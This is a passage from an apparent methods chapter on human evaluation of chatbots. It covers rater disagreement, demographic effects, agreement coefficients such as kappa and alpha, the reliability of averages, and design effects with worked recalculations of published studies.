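One expert's ratings cannot represent those of all experts. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience judge answers to 70 questions about medicines. All three preferred the answers of a hospital's drug information service to those of ChatGPT 3.5, but they reported factual errors in 32, 23 and 39 of the chatbot's answers, respectively. With only one of these doctors, the study could have found an error rate as low as 33% or as high as 56%. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but doctors who rate newer models may differ just as much.

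People with different kinds of expertise also describe errors differently. Martin-Boyle and colleagues first had two scientists comment on 68 answers about their own papers. The scientists and a language model developer then assigned short labels, called codes, to the problems. Of the 49 codes, both sides used 20, only the scientists used 15, and only the developer used 14. For example, one answer about testing a microphone array left out the main test. The developer labelled it as lacking detail, while the scientist also saw that it confused the order of the tests.

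Some of the 15 extra codes were positive, such as "accurate", and others, such as "misleading", described the effect of an error. The developer was also working from the scientists' comments. The extra codes therefore can't be counted as 15 kinds of error that the developer would have missed. They show that the two professions sort problems differently, but not how many problems each would find alone.

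In the second stage, the ten other scientists read answers to their own questions, first without guidance and then with a checklist. Unguided, all ten noticed that answers misinterpreted their papers, but only one noticed invented details in citations, and that was by chance, because the system had got that scientist's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight more found such errors according to the results table, although the text names only five. A checklist can therefore reveal errors that even a paper's author overlooks, and it is cheaper than recruiting a second kind of expert.

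Experts sometimes disagree because they have different ideas about good practice. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging does not resolve. If all 12 experts on a panel come from the same clinic, they may agree only because they had the same training.

Ling and colleagues found limited agreement among finance professionals. In their pilot, about ten professionals voted on three briefs for each of 101 queries, and one brief won more than 60% of the votes on only 25 queries. Random voting would produce roughly 6 to 12 such results, so the professionals shared some standards, but most queries had no clear favourite.

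Careful non-experts can categorize text as well as experts when the text contains everything they need. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examines how people sort texts from three earlier studies into categories. Careful non-experts disagreed with the original experts no more than they disagreed with each other. Agreement between experts was 60% on texts that language models also disagreed on, compared with 93% on easier ones. These results do not apply to factual questions, where raters need outside knowledge.

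### Age, politics and ethnicity

In HUMAINE, one of the largest studies of how demographic background affects preferences between chatbots, 23,404 people compared 28 models. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but among people aged 55 and over it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

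Older participants also declared ties more often, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% in the youngest group. The difference is only 2.8 percentage points, though the paper describes it as a 29% rise in indecisiveness.

Ranks can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a slight change in the votes could move one of them several places. Participants also chose their own topics. If younger people asked for different things than older people, the models may have changed rank because of the requests rather than the participants' tastes.

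A study can rule out that explanation by showing everyone the same text. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had every rater judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. They recruited 123 Americans and aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups formed by three age bands and four ethnic categories. After they removed 19 raters for careless work, 104 remained:

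| Age band | Raters | Ethnic category | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 49 | White | 25 |
| Millennials | 28 | Black | 23 |
| Generation X and older | 27 | Latino | 22 |
| | | Asian | 21 |
| | | Multiracial | 13 |

Raters agreed with each other more in some ethnic groups than in others, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by one measure and white raters by two others. The groups are also so small that one multiracial rater accounts for almost 8 points of that group's verdict on any conversation. Despite the plan for equal numbers, the panel had almost twice as many raters from Generation Z as from either older age band.

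Some preferences do not seem to vary by group. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that participants in the PRISM dataset tended to prefer answers that sounded less human, with no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

### Group averages and individual raters

Even a clear difference between groups reveals little about a particular member, and assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic information helps predict how individuals rate online comments. They used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 people on whether comments were toxic, and trained a model to predict each person's judgements. They then added information about the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

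The extra information did not significantly improve the model's score. For women, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without information about gender and 62.25 with it. When the researchers assigned people to groups at random, it scored 62.41.

The model was trained on each person's other judgements, so it may already have captured any effect of gender from those. *Beyond Demographics*, a later study by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), addressed this objection by also testing a model on people whose ratings were not in its training data. The study used five datasets with 2,614 raters, including the 104 from DICES. Adding the new raters' age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved predictions. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, identifying the individual rater improved predictions much more than adding demographic traits did.

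These results are compatible with the differences in HUMAINE. Suppose 55% of older people and 45% of younger people prefer system A to system B. A would win with a panel of older people and lose with a panel of younger ones, so the difference matters to a company choosing between them. But someone who guessed each person's vote from their age would be right only 55% of the time.

One older rater on a small panel can't represent older people. Experience related to the question may matter more than a demographic category such as age. In the study by Wang and colleagues, age, gender and education did not significantly predict how lay participants rated the models' answers compared with the therapists', but experience of therapy did. For a question about banning cars, researchers might learn more by asking raters whether they can walk far than by asking their age.

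### Reporting a panel of fewer than a hundred

Readers need to know how the raters were recruited. In the studies above, the ten scientists in the second stage came from one NASA research centre, and the specialist and the three doctors who judged medical answers had co-written the papers. Wang and colleagues paid each lay participant $10 but entered the therapists in a draw for a single $100 gift card, which probably attracted therapists who were already interested in the subject. The ratings still have value, but the way raters were recruited affects whom they can represent.

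A report on a small panel should include:

- where the researchers found the raters, what they told them and what they paid
- how many people they excluded, why, and from which groups
- how they defined an expert, and whether they checked qualifications
- how much the raters had used AI
- the number of people and votes in each group, with each group's result
- the result before and after any reweighting, and the population used as the target

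The raw counts are especially useful because readers can use them to calculate the result for a different mix of experts and lay people. For example, readers who know that A won 42 of 60 expert votes and 84 of 240 lay votes can work out what A's share would be if a tenth of the users were experts.

Researchers should avoid general claims about groups represented by only about a dozen panelists. In the invented study, the gap between experts and laypeople is 35 points. If each person's five votes all went the same way, the 95% confidence interval for that gap would run from about 6 to 64 points. For the same reason, finding no significant difference in a study with 12 experts does not show that experts and laypeople agree.

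Claims about a small group's opinion of one system are even less reliable. Wang and colleagues report that people with more than ten years of therapy thought especially highly of Llama. Only nine participants had that much experience, and each judged one answer from Llama. Researchers are also more likely to get such findings by chance when they compare more subgroups.

The patients in the surgery study included three people without any formal qualification. They gave the doctors' answers an average of 4.3 for empathy, while the averages in the other educational groups ranged from 2.8 to 3.4. According to the abstract, less educated patients preferred the chatbot more strongly, but the results section says that they rated the doctors' answers higher. A developer who wanted to adapt a chatbot to patients' education would need a new study with many more people at each level.

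## What agreement among raters shows

Researchers often report how far their raters agreed, as evidence that the ratings can be trusted. But a good panel needs three separate properties:

- Its raters agree with each other, so two people who judge the same answer usually give the same verdict.
- Its average is repeatable, so another panel of the same size, recruited in the same way, would produce nearly the same average.
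- It is right, so the answers it rates as more accurate really are more accurate.

Agreement and repeatability are aspects of reliability, which is separate from validity, or whether a measurement is right. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer is reliable because its readings are consistent, but it is not accurate.

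### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of rater pairs who give an item the same rating. Suppose ten raters judge one question, and seven vote for system A and three for system B. Ten raters form 45 pairs. Both raters chose A in 21 pairs and B in three, so agreement is 24 out of 45, or 53%. Raters who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time on average, so a seven-to-three vote shows only slightly more agreement than chance.

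Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If p₀ is the observed agreement between two raters and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

To calculate pₑ, the agreement expected by chance, researchers assume that each rater assigns labels at random but uses each label as often as in the actual ratings. As in the hate speech experiment, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than chance predicts.

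Krippendorff's alpha does the same job with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The observed disagreement is how much ratings of the same item differ. The expected disagreement is how much two ratings drawn at random from the whole study differ. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits the invented study, where each rater sees only a sixth of the questions. It can also treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

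There is no fixed value below which agreement is too low. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* repeated 14 text-labelling studies and found an average alpha of 0.61 in the more reliable half and 0.28 in the less reliable half.

A percentage and a kappa from the same study may also cover different items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 language models with human votes, and reports that 85% agreement on one benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so chance alone does not explain the gap. The percentage excludes comparisons that people called ties, but the kappa probably includes them.

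### How 90% agreement can give a negative kappa

Suppose two raters judge whether 100 answers are good or bad:

| | Rater 2: good | Rater 2: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: good | 90 | 5 |
| Rater 1: bad | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90 answers. Each calls 95 answers good, so with random labels both would say "good" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the answers and "bad" on 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and

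kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05.

Alpha is also about −0.05. When nearly all answers are good, raters will usually agree even by chance, so the coefficient depends on the few answers that at least one rater calls bad. These two raters never called the same answer bad. If they had both called the same four answers bad and disagreed on six others, each calling three of them bad, agreement would have risen only to 94%, but kappa would have been 0.54. If they had agreed on 45 good answers and 45 bad ones and disagreed on ten, each calling five of them bad, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

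This happens in real studies. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates legal issues that a model extracted from court judgments, raters gave the form of the summaries the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess academic writing, found slightly negative alphas on two criteria where raters gave almost every submission the same label but made their few exceptions for different submissions. The problem can also appear when researchers split their data. In *RedactionBench* (2026), alpha fell when researchers calculated it only for text that nearly everyone would black out, although people agreed about that text. The researchers in the invented study could therefore get a low alpha for factual questions just because both systems answer most of them well.

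*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether kappa is at fault. Kilem Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement as if every rating were a guess. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the things measured are nearly all alike. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.89 for the table above. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) sets out AC1's advantages using three evaluators' judgements of 57 clinical trials.

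Which coefficient is better depends on what the ratings are for. These two raters are no help to a company that wants to find and repair bad answers, because they did not agree on a single bad answer, and a kappa of −0.05 describes that well. If the company only wants to know what share of answers people find acceptable, both raters give 95%. The table of counts serves both purposes, so researchers should publish it with any coefficient.

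### The reliability of an average

Averaging makes ratings more repeatable. Treat each score as the sum of a shared part, which depends on the answer and is the same for every rater, and an individual part, which differs from rater to rater. When researchers add up the scores of k raters, the shared part becomes k times as large, so its variance grows by k². The individual parts partly cancel, and their variance grows only by k. If the shared part makes up a share r of the variance in one rater's scores, the reliability of the average is

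k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.3 and ten raters, it gives 3 / 3.7 = 0.81.

| Reliability of one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

A reliability of 0.81 means that if two panels of ten raters scored the same answers, their averages would correlate at about 0.81. So a panel's averages can be fairly stable even when its individual raters agree rather poorly.

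Agreement figures measure how consistently raters tell individual answers apart. The overall result can be repeatable even when raters do not agree about any particular question. Suppose every rater has a 60% chance of voting for system A on every question. Two raters then agree 52% of the time, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero. But A's share of 300 votes would still be close to 60% from panel to panel.

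### Ten raters who miss the same error

Suppose ten raters believe system A's false explanation about starch and sugar, and all give it 5 out of 5 for accuracy. They agree perfectly, and ten more people like them would give the same average. Their mistake counts as reliability in the Spearman–Brown formula because they all share it.

Suppose one of the ten raters is a baker who knows the explanation is false and gives it a 1. Agreement falls, and a researcher who removes outliers to raise it would delete the only correct score.

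Norman and colleagues found a similar pattern in two of the language models they tested as judges. Both models were consistent when they judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of at least 0.95, but they favoured answers in one position. For one of them, Qwen 3 8B, one position's share of wins was 19 percentage points from an even split. Some of the consistency arose because the researchers had switched off the randomness in the models' answers. People are less consistent, but they can share a preference for long or confident answers, which an agreement coefficient can't detect.

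### Finding the cause of disagreement

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) points out that low agreement may reflect an ambiguous task, several valid interpretations or inconsistent raters. Raters can also differ in strictness. In *Exposía*, one group of graders scored a criterion about 0.3 points lower than the other, mostly by giving a 1 where the other gave a 2. And if two answers are almost equally good, people may choose between them almost at random.

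A coefficient can't distinguish these causes, but researchers can build tests into the study:

| Test | Careless raters | Vague instructions | Different views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show an item twice | Often change their verdict | May change their verdict | Mostly repeat it |
| Include items with an obvious verdict | Fail some | Pass | Pass |
| Compare particular raters | Agree with nobody | Agree poorly throughout | Agree within camps |
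| Look at the scores for each item | Scattered on every item | Scattered where the wording is unclear | Clustered around two or more scores |
| Clarify the instructions | Little change | Agreement rises | Little change, unless the instructions impose a view |

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people scored how similar two answers to the same question were, from 1 to 5, with three people scoring each pair. Agreement among raters (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Each person also scored three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the answers' positions swapped. Their two scores for meaning were identical in 19 of 24 cases and never differed by more than one point. As an attention check, some pairs contained two identical answers, and raters gave these the top score in 46 of 48 judgements.

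The raters were evidently paying attention, and they seem to have had stable but different ideas of what "similar in meaning" covers. Different raters were more than one point apart in 18.5% of comparisons. With only 24 repeats, the true rate at which the same rater's scores differ by that much could be as high as 14%, so the evidence is only suggestive. Some raters may also have remembered their first score.

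Repeated ratings also show how much agreement researchers can expect among raters. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people who rated five questions twice gave the same score 82% of the time. Disagreement between raters on about 18% of scores therefore needs no explanation beyond each rater's own inconsistency.

Attention checks catch only gross carelessness. As the experiment with smart locks showed, people can pass them and still overlook most errors.

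Comparing raters in pairs can show where disagreement comes from. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), raters labelled whether texts contained stigma. Exact agreement fell to 39% when a new rater joined in the third round. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The drop came from the newcomer, who may have been careless or may have had a broader idea of stigma.

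The same method works for groups. In the example with professional advisers and laypeople, 70% of the advisers' votes and 35% of the laypeople's went to system A. If those shares held on every question, two advisers would agree 58% of the time and two laypeople 55%, but an adviser and a layperson would agree only 44% of the time. Carelessness would not make raters agree more often within groups than between them.

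Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, propose that poor raters can be spotted because they regularly disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with anyone else in particular. In a large crowd, someone with an unusual but considered opinion will usually find others who share it. But on a small panel, the only disabled driver may agree with nobody about banning cars, and the rule would remove her. The rule is also hard to apply in the invented study, where two raters have only 2.5 questions in common on average. To use it, the researchers would have to give everyone a few of the same questions.

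The split of votes on each question can also help show whether raters agree. If raters decided every vote by coin toss, about three of 30 questions with ten votes each would still split 8–2 or more unevenly. Finding 12 such questions would mean that raters share some preferences. With scores, five 1s and five 5s have the same average as ten 3s, but they suggest two groups of raters with opposing views.

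Researchers can test whether instructions are too vague by rewriting them and checking whether agreement rises, as it did in the hate speech experiment. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a related case in *How Far Are We?*, which compared automatic scores for mathematical modelling reports with experts' scores. Agreement was 0.012 (where 1 is perfect) when the automatic scores used general criteria, and 0.673 when they used criteria written for each problem. However, the comparison favoured the problem-specific criteria because the experts had used them too.

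Aroyo and Welty describe a guideline that made raters consistent but wrong. Raters were told to treat geographic relations as static, so they marked Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her having gone elsewhere to get away from the city.

### Seven readers of the same stories

A study from November 2026 shows how far individual raters can spread. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair contained one story by a reasoning model, which developers have trained to work through problems before answering, and one by a model without that training. There were 20 pairs for each of three comparisons:

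| Comparison | Votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, usual setting, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43% to 78% |
| GPT-5, longer reasoning, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 46% to 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27% to 58% |

Over all 60 pairs, the reasoning models won 55.2% of the votes, but one reader chose them 36.7% of the time and another 80%. If all seven readers had the same 55.2% chance of choosing the reasoning model, 95% of readers would choose it between 43% and 68% of the time. A study with only one of these two readers would have found a clear winner, but the winner would have depended on which reader it used.

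Across the six questions about each pair, raw agreement averaged 53.9% and alpha averaged 0.070. Reliability was 0.08 for a single reader and 0.33 for the average of all seven. The researchers argue that the readers disagreed because their tastes differed, not because they were careless. They call a majority vote at this level of agreement "a fragile artifact of the specific annotator sample".

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. One reader took a median of 108 seconds to read two stories of about 500 words each and answer six questions. The researchers kept this person's votes, partly because removing them changed the results by at most 1.9 points. But removing the votes of someone who had tossed a coin would have changed the overall share by only about one point. The researchers also note that all seven readers agreed on three pairs. Seven people tossing coins would all agree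 on about one pair in 60, and they would all agree on three or more of the study's pairs about 7% of the time.

Most readers' overall choice matched their choice on at least one particular quality, such as engagement. Random clicking would not produce this match, but a halo effect could. The spread from 36.7% to 80% is stronger evidence against random clicking, because the order of the stories was random and a reader who clicked without looking would have ended up near 50%. Nobody read the same story twice, so the study can't show whether readers would have repeated their choices.

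The stories may also have been too similar in quality. The average of five readers had a reliability of 0.60 in an earlier study with the same criteria, but would have only about 0.27 in the new study. The earlier stories included human writing and the work of much weaker models, so readers had larger differences to agree about. The new study also did not allow ties, so readers with no preference still had to vote.

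### Disagreement as noise and as a finding

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each item has a correct rating and that raters miss it in different directions. They take a majority vote or an average, or discard items on which people disagree. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts that a single answer makes sense when people largely agree, for example on whether a picture contains a bird. But she argues that questions such as whether a comment is toxic can have several plausible answers, and that a majority vote hides this. She calls these plausible differences "human label variation" and keeps "error" for things like slips of attention.

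Aroyo and Welty write that "disagreement is not noise but signal", and that outside mathematics truth is relative and closely tied to consensus. In their experiments, people marked which medical relation a sentence expressed. On one sentence, all 13 votes went to the same relation, and on another, 12 votes were spread over five options. They could see from the spread that the second sentence was unclear, which a majority vote would have hidden.

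The evidence supports the claim about signal much better than the claim about truth. If truth were consensus, the ten people who believed the explanation about starch and sugar would be right. The claim about signal doesn't require truth to be consensus, and it also fits questions on which people can disagree without anyone being mistaken.

This view has since gained support. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and criticised a "consensus trap", in which researchers treat human disagreement as a technical fault. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends the argument to experts and treats their disagreement as part of what researchers should study.

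But raters also make mistakes, and these can look like differences of opinion. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences and explained their choices, then reviewed their own explanations and each other's. The researchers had picked 500 items on which earlier raters disagreed, yet many that had several labels at first had only one after the review. The number of items with several labels fell when people checked their own work, and fell further when they checked their colleagues'. Self-checks are better evidence of error, because colleagues may also reject an unusual but defensible reading. Plank lists separating errors from real variation as an open problem.

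The choice between the two approaches can depend on the type of question. If raters in the invented study disagree about whether an explanation of stale bread is accurate, some of them are wrong, and the researchers should look up the answer. If they split 5–5 on an answer about banning cars and give the same votes a day later, the split is the result, and an average would hide it. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of such a split. Aroyo and Welty needed at least 15 people per sentence before the distribution settled, and they expect the number to vary between tasks.

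Plank also asks researchers to publish each person's ratings separately, even if only for a small part of the data. Others can then calculate whichever agreement coefficient they prefer, look for groups of raters who agree with each other, and check whether one rater caused most of the disagreement.

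## How many people and how many questions

The margins of error in the first section assume that votes are independent, like coin tosses. But in the invented study, 60 people cast the 300 votes on advice questions, five each, and those votes cover only 30 questions, with ten votes on each. A rater who likes short answers will probably choose the shorter one all five times, so her fifth vote adds little information to the first four. If system A gives unusually good advice about the broken heating, most of the ten people who read it will choose A. Votes that share a rater or a question tend to go the same way, so these 300 votes contain less information than 300 independent votes would.

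### Questions are a sample too

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark warned against treating the words sampled in a language experiment as if they were all the words there are. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) retell his example in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*. Two researchers test the same hypothesis, each with a different sample of 20 words. Both make this mistake, and they get statistically significant results that contradict each other.

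Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect" fallacy. Statisticians call a factor fixed if the conclusions concern only the cases in the study, and random if those cases are a sample from a larger set. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, tests that allow for only one of the two samples, people or words, can report non-existent differences at least ten times as often as they should.

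Psychologists mostly went on ignoring the problem, according to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny. Their 2017 review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describes the usual shortcut, which is to average each participant's responses and then compare the averages, as if the choice of words or faces made no difference. The review mentions a field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 "targets", the things participants respond to.

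Treating the questions as fixed is correct if nobody wants to draw conclusions about other questions. As Wolsiefer explains, the results then apply to new participants, but only with exactly the same stimuli. That might be enough for a company whose help page answers 30 fixed questions, but it is not enough for researchers who want to know which system gives better advice, because users will ask other questions.

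### The variance of an average vote

Count a vote for system A as 1 and a vote for system B as 0. Each vote is then the sum of four parts:

vote = A's overall share + the rater's leaning + the item's leaning + a residual.

The rater's leaning is how much more or less often than average this person votes for A. The item's leaning is how much more or less often than average people vote for A on this question. Luck can favour one system on a question, because each system answers only once, but difficulty by itself does not, since both answer the same question. The residual covers everything else, such as a rater's interest in one topic or an arbitrary choice.

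The last three parts vary, and the variance of each (its average squared distance from its mean) is a variance component. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n. In the overall average, the raters' leanings average out over the number of raters, the items' leanings over the number of items, and the residuals over the number of votes. Variances of independent parts add up, so

variance of A's share = rater component / raters + item component / items + residual component / votes.

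The formula assumes that every rater casts the same number of votes and every item receives the same number. For the advice questions, suppose the variance components are 0.025 for raters, 0.0375 for questions and 0.1875 for the rest. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a fair coin toss. If A's overall share of the votes is 50%, its share would be between about 31% and 69% on two thirds of the questions, and between about 34% and 66% for two thirds of the raters.

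| Source | Component | Divided by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.0250 | 60 | 0.000417 |
| Items | 0.0375 | 30 | 0.001250 |
| Residual | 0.1875 | 300 | 0.000625 |
| Total | 0.2500 | | 0.002292 |

The standard error is the square root of the total variance, 4.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of ±9.4 points. With 300 independent votes, the variance would be 0.25 / 300 = 0.000833 and the margin ±5.7 points.

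The ratio of the two variances, 2.75, is the design effect. The 300 votes carry about as much information as 109 independent ones (300 / 2.75). In an earlier example, system A won 58% of the votes on advice questions. If the votes were independent, the confidence interval would run from 52% to 64%, and A would be ahead. Adjusted for the design effect, the interval runs from 49% to 67%, so a tie is possible.

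More than half of the total variance comes from the items, and recruiting more people does not reduce that part. With an unlimited number of raters, the first and third contributions would vanish, but the margin would still be ±6.9 points. The researchers would know almost exactly what people think of these 30 pairs of answers, but not how the two systems compare on other requests for advice.

### Other assumptions and other designs

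The three components are assumptions, and the margin depends on them:

| Rater component | Item component | Residual component | Margin with 60 raters | Margin with unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.1875 | ±9.4 | ±6.9 |
| 0.0125 | 0.01875 | 0.21875 | ±7.7 | ±4.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.125 | ±12.0 | ±9.8 |
| 0.0375 | 0.025 | 0.1875 | ±8.9 | ±5.7 |
| 0.025 | 0 | 0.225 | ±6.7 | 0 |

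In the last row, one system is better than the other by the same amount on every question. Two versions of one chatbot that differ only in tone might come close to this. Two chatbots from different companies will probably have different strengths, so the item component will be larger.

With the original components, doubling the panel to 120 people, who cast 600 votes, reduces the margin from ±9.4 to ±8.2 points. Doubling the questions to 60, with the same 60 people and 300 votes, reduces it to ±8.0. The second change also takes less work from participants, because it adds no reading.

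Judd and colleagues give two rules of thumb that fit these figures. If raters and items have similar variance components, enlarging the smaller sample usually helps more. Otherwise, enlarging the sample with the larger component helps more.

Researchers can also reduce the item component by choosing questions that resemble each other. If all 30 advice questions were about landlords, A's lead would probably vary less from question to question and the margin of error would shrink. But the result would apply only to advice about landlords. Judd and colleagues make the same point about studies of faces, where researchers often edit out beards and other peculiarities.

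### Estimating the components

Researchers can estimate the item component from how much A's share varies between questions. If every vote were a coin toss, A's share across 30 questions with ten votes each would have a standard deviation of about 16 points. With the assumed components it is about 24 points, and the excess comes from real differences between the questions. For raters with five votes each, the figures are 22 and 26 points.

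A spreadsheet is enough to get the margin. The researchers calculate the variance of A's overall share in three ways: from the spread of the 30 question averages, from the spread of the 60 rater averages, and as if all votes were independent. They add the first two and subtract the third:

0.001958 + 0.001167 − 0.000833 = 0.002292.

The first figure includes the full item contribution but divides the rater component by 300 votes instead of 60 raters. The second includes the full rater contribution but divides the item component by 300 votes instead of the number of items. Subtracting the third removes both wrongly divided parts and the duplicate residual. A researcher who used only the rater averages, the shortcut that Judd and colleagues criticise, would report a margin of ±6.7 points instead of ±9.4.

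Thirty questions give only a rough estimate of the item component. If its true value is 0.0375, a 95% interval for it might run from about 0.01 to 0.09. The margin for A's share could then range from about ±8 to ±12 points.

Mixed-effects models estimate all the components at once and can handle missing votes and uneven workloads. They contain fixed effects, such as the difference between two systems, and random effects, such as the tendencies of particular raters and items. Researchers assume the random effects come from bell-shaped distributions, and the software searches for the variances that make the observed ratings most probable. For votes, researchers usually use a logistic version, which works with the odds of choosing A, so its components are on a different scale from those above.

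*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to compare a chatbot with diabetes specialists. The researchers combined real glucose readings with invented patient profiles to make 12 cases, and chose 12 questions for each. Six clinicians answered the questions for two cases each, and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 answered all 144. The same clinicians then rated the answers without being told who had written them, and no one rated their own. Three clinicians rated each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria, which produced 864 ratings.

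The model for the average of the six criteria was

rating = clinicians' average + difference if the chatbot wrote the answer + rater's strictness + level of the case + residual.

The estimated difference was 0.782 points in the chatbot's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.692 to 0.872, which is very narrow for a panel of six.

A likely reason is that the model, as Guo and colleagues describe it, has only random intercepts. These account for some raters being stricter than others, but a strict rater marks down both kinds of answer, so strictness has little effect on the difference between them. The model would need random slopes to account for some clinicians preferring the chatbot's answers more strongly than others do. Such differences seem plausible here, because recognising a chatbot may influence a rating, and the clinicians were not equally good at recognising it. Five of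 them correctly guessed who had written an answer at least 82% of the time, and the sixth only half the time.

Suppose the preference for the chatbot varied between clinicians with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With six raters, this variation alone contributes a standard error of 0.5 / √6 = 0.20, compared with the earlier 0.046. Combining the two gives an interval from about 0.37 to 1.19, which would be a little wider if it allowed for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from six people. The chatbot would still be ahead, but the size of its lead would be much less certain.

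The clinicians who wrote the answers are also a sample. Their average answer lengths ranged from 40 to 191 words, so the chatbot might have done better or worse against six other specialists.

### "Fool Me, Fool Me" recalculated

Readers who have only the published totals can also use the design effect. In Experiment A of the study by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, 74 people each made five choices between plain and marked text, and they chose plain text in 223 of the 370 cases. The researchers used a chi-square test, which measures how far a result is from an even split. The result was 15.6, with a p-value of 0.00008, the probability of a split at least this uneven if nobody had a preference.

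The test assumes 370 independent choices. If each person makes m choices and any two of them correlate at r, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × r.

A correlation of 0.5 seems reasonable, because the choice was essentially the same all five times, and someone who finds crossed-out text ugly will probably find it ugly in every pair. With m = 5, the design effect is 3. Dividing the chi-square by 3 gives 5.2, and the p-value rises to about 0.02. The true correlation is unknown:

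| Correlation between one person's choices | Design effect | Chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.6 | 0.00008 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 7.8 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3.9 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.1 | 0.08 |

Anyone with the raw data could check whether each person's choices were correlated by counting the people who chose the same version all five times. If the choices were independent, only about seven of the 74 people would have done so. A count of forty would indicate a high correlation.

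The evidence from Experiments C and D that people preferred false answers to admissions of ignorance is much stronger. Even if everyone had made the same choice all five times, so that each person counted as only one observation, both p-values would be about 0.001.

Correlation between choices would weaken the comparison between Experiments A and B most. The share of choices for plain text was nine percentage points lower when people also had to judge a sentence. If the choices were independent, the p-value for that drop is 0.01. With a design effect of 3, it is 0.15, and the confidence interval runs from a drop of 21 points to a rise of 3. Having to use the information may have changed people's choices, but the experiments do not establish that it did.

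The paper does not say whether all participants saw the same five pairs. It describes the answers as prepared in advance and the order of the pairs as random, which suggests that they did. If so, the study has 74 raters but only five items.

A sign test can allow for this by counting how many of the five pairs had a majority for plain text. If there were no general preference, all five majorities would be for the same format with probability 2/32. The two-sided p-value therefore cannot fall below 0.0625, however many people take part. A test that also uses the size of each majority could give a lower value if the five majorities were similar, but the paper does not report them separately.

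If the item component is 0.0375, as in the invented study, five items give a margin of ±17 points even with unlimited raters. Plain text was ten points above an even split, which is within that margin. The real component may be smaller, since the markings looked alike in every pair, but five texts are too few to estimate it.

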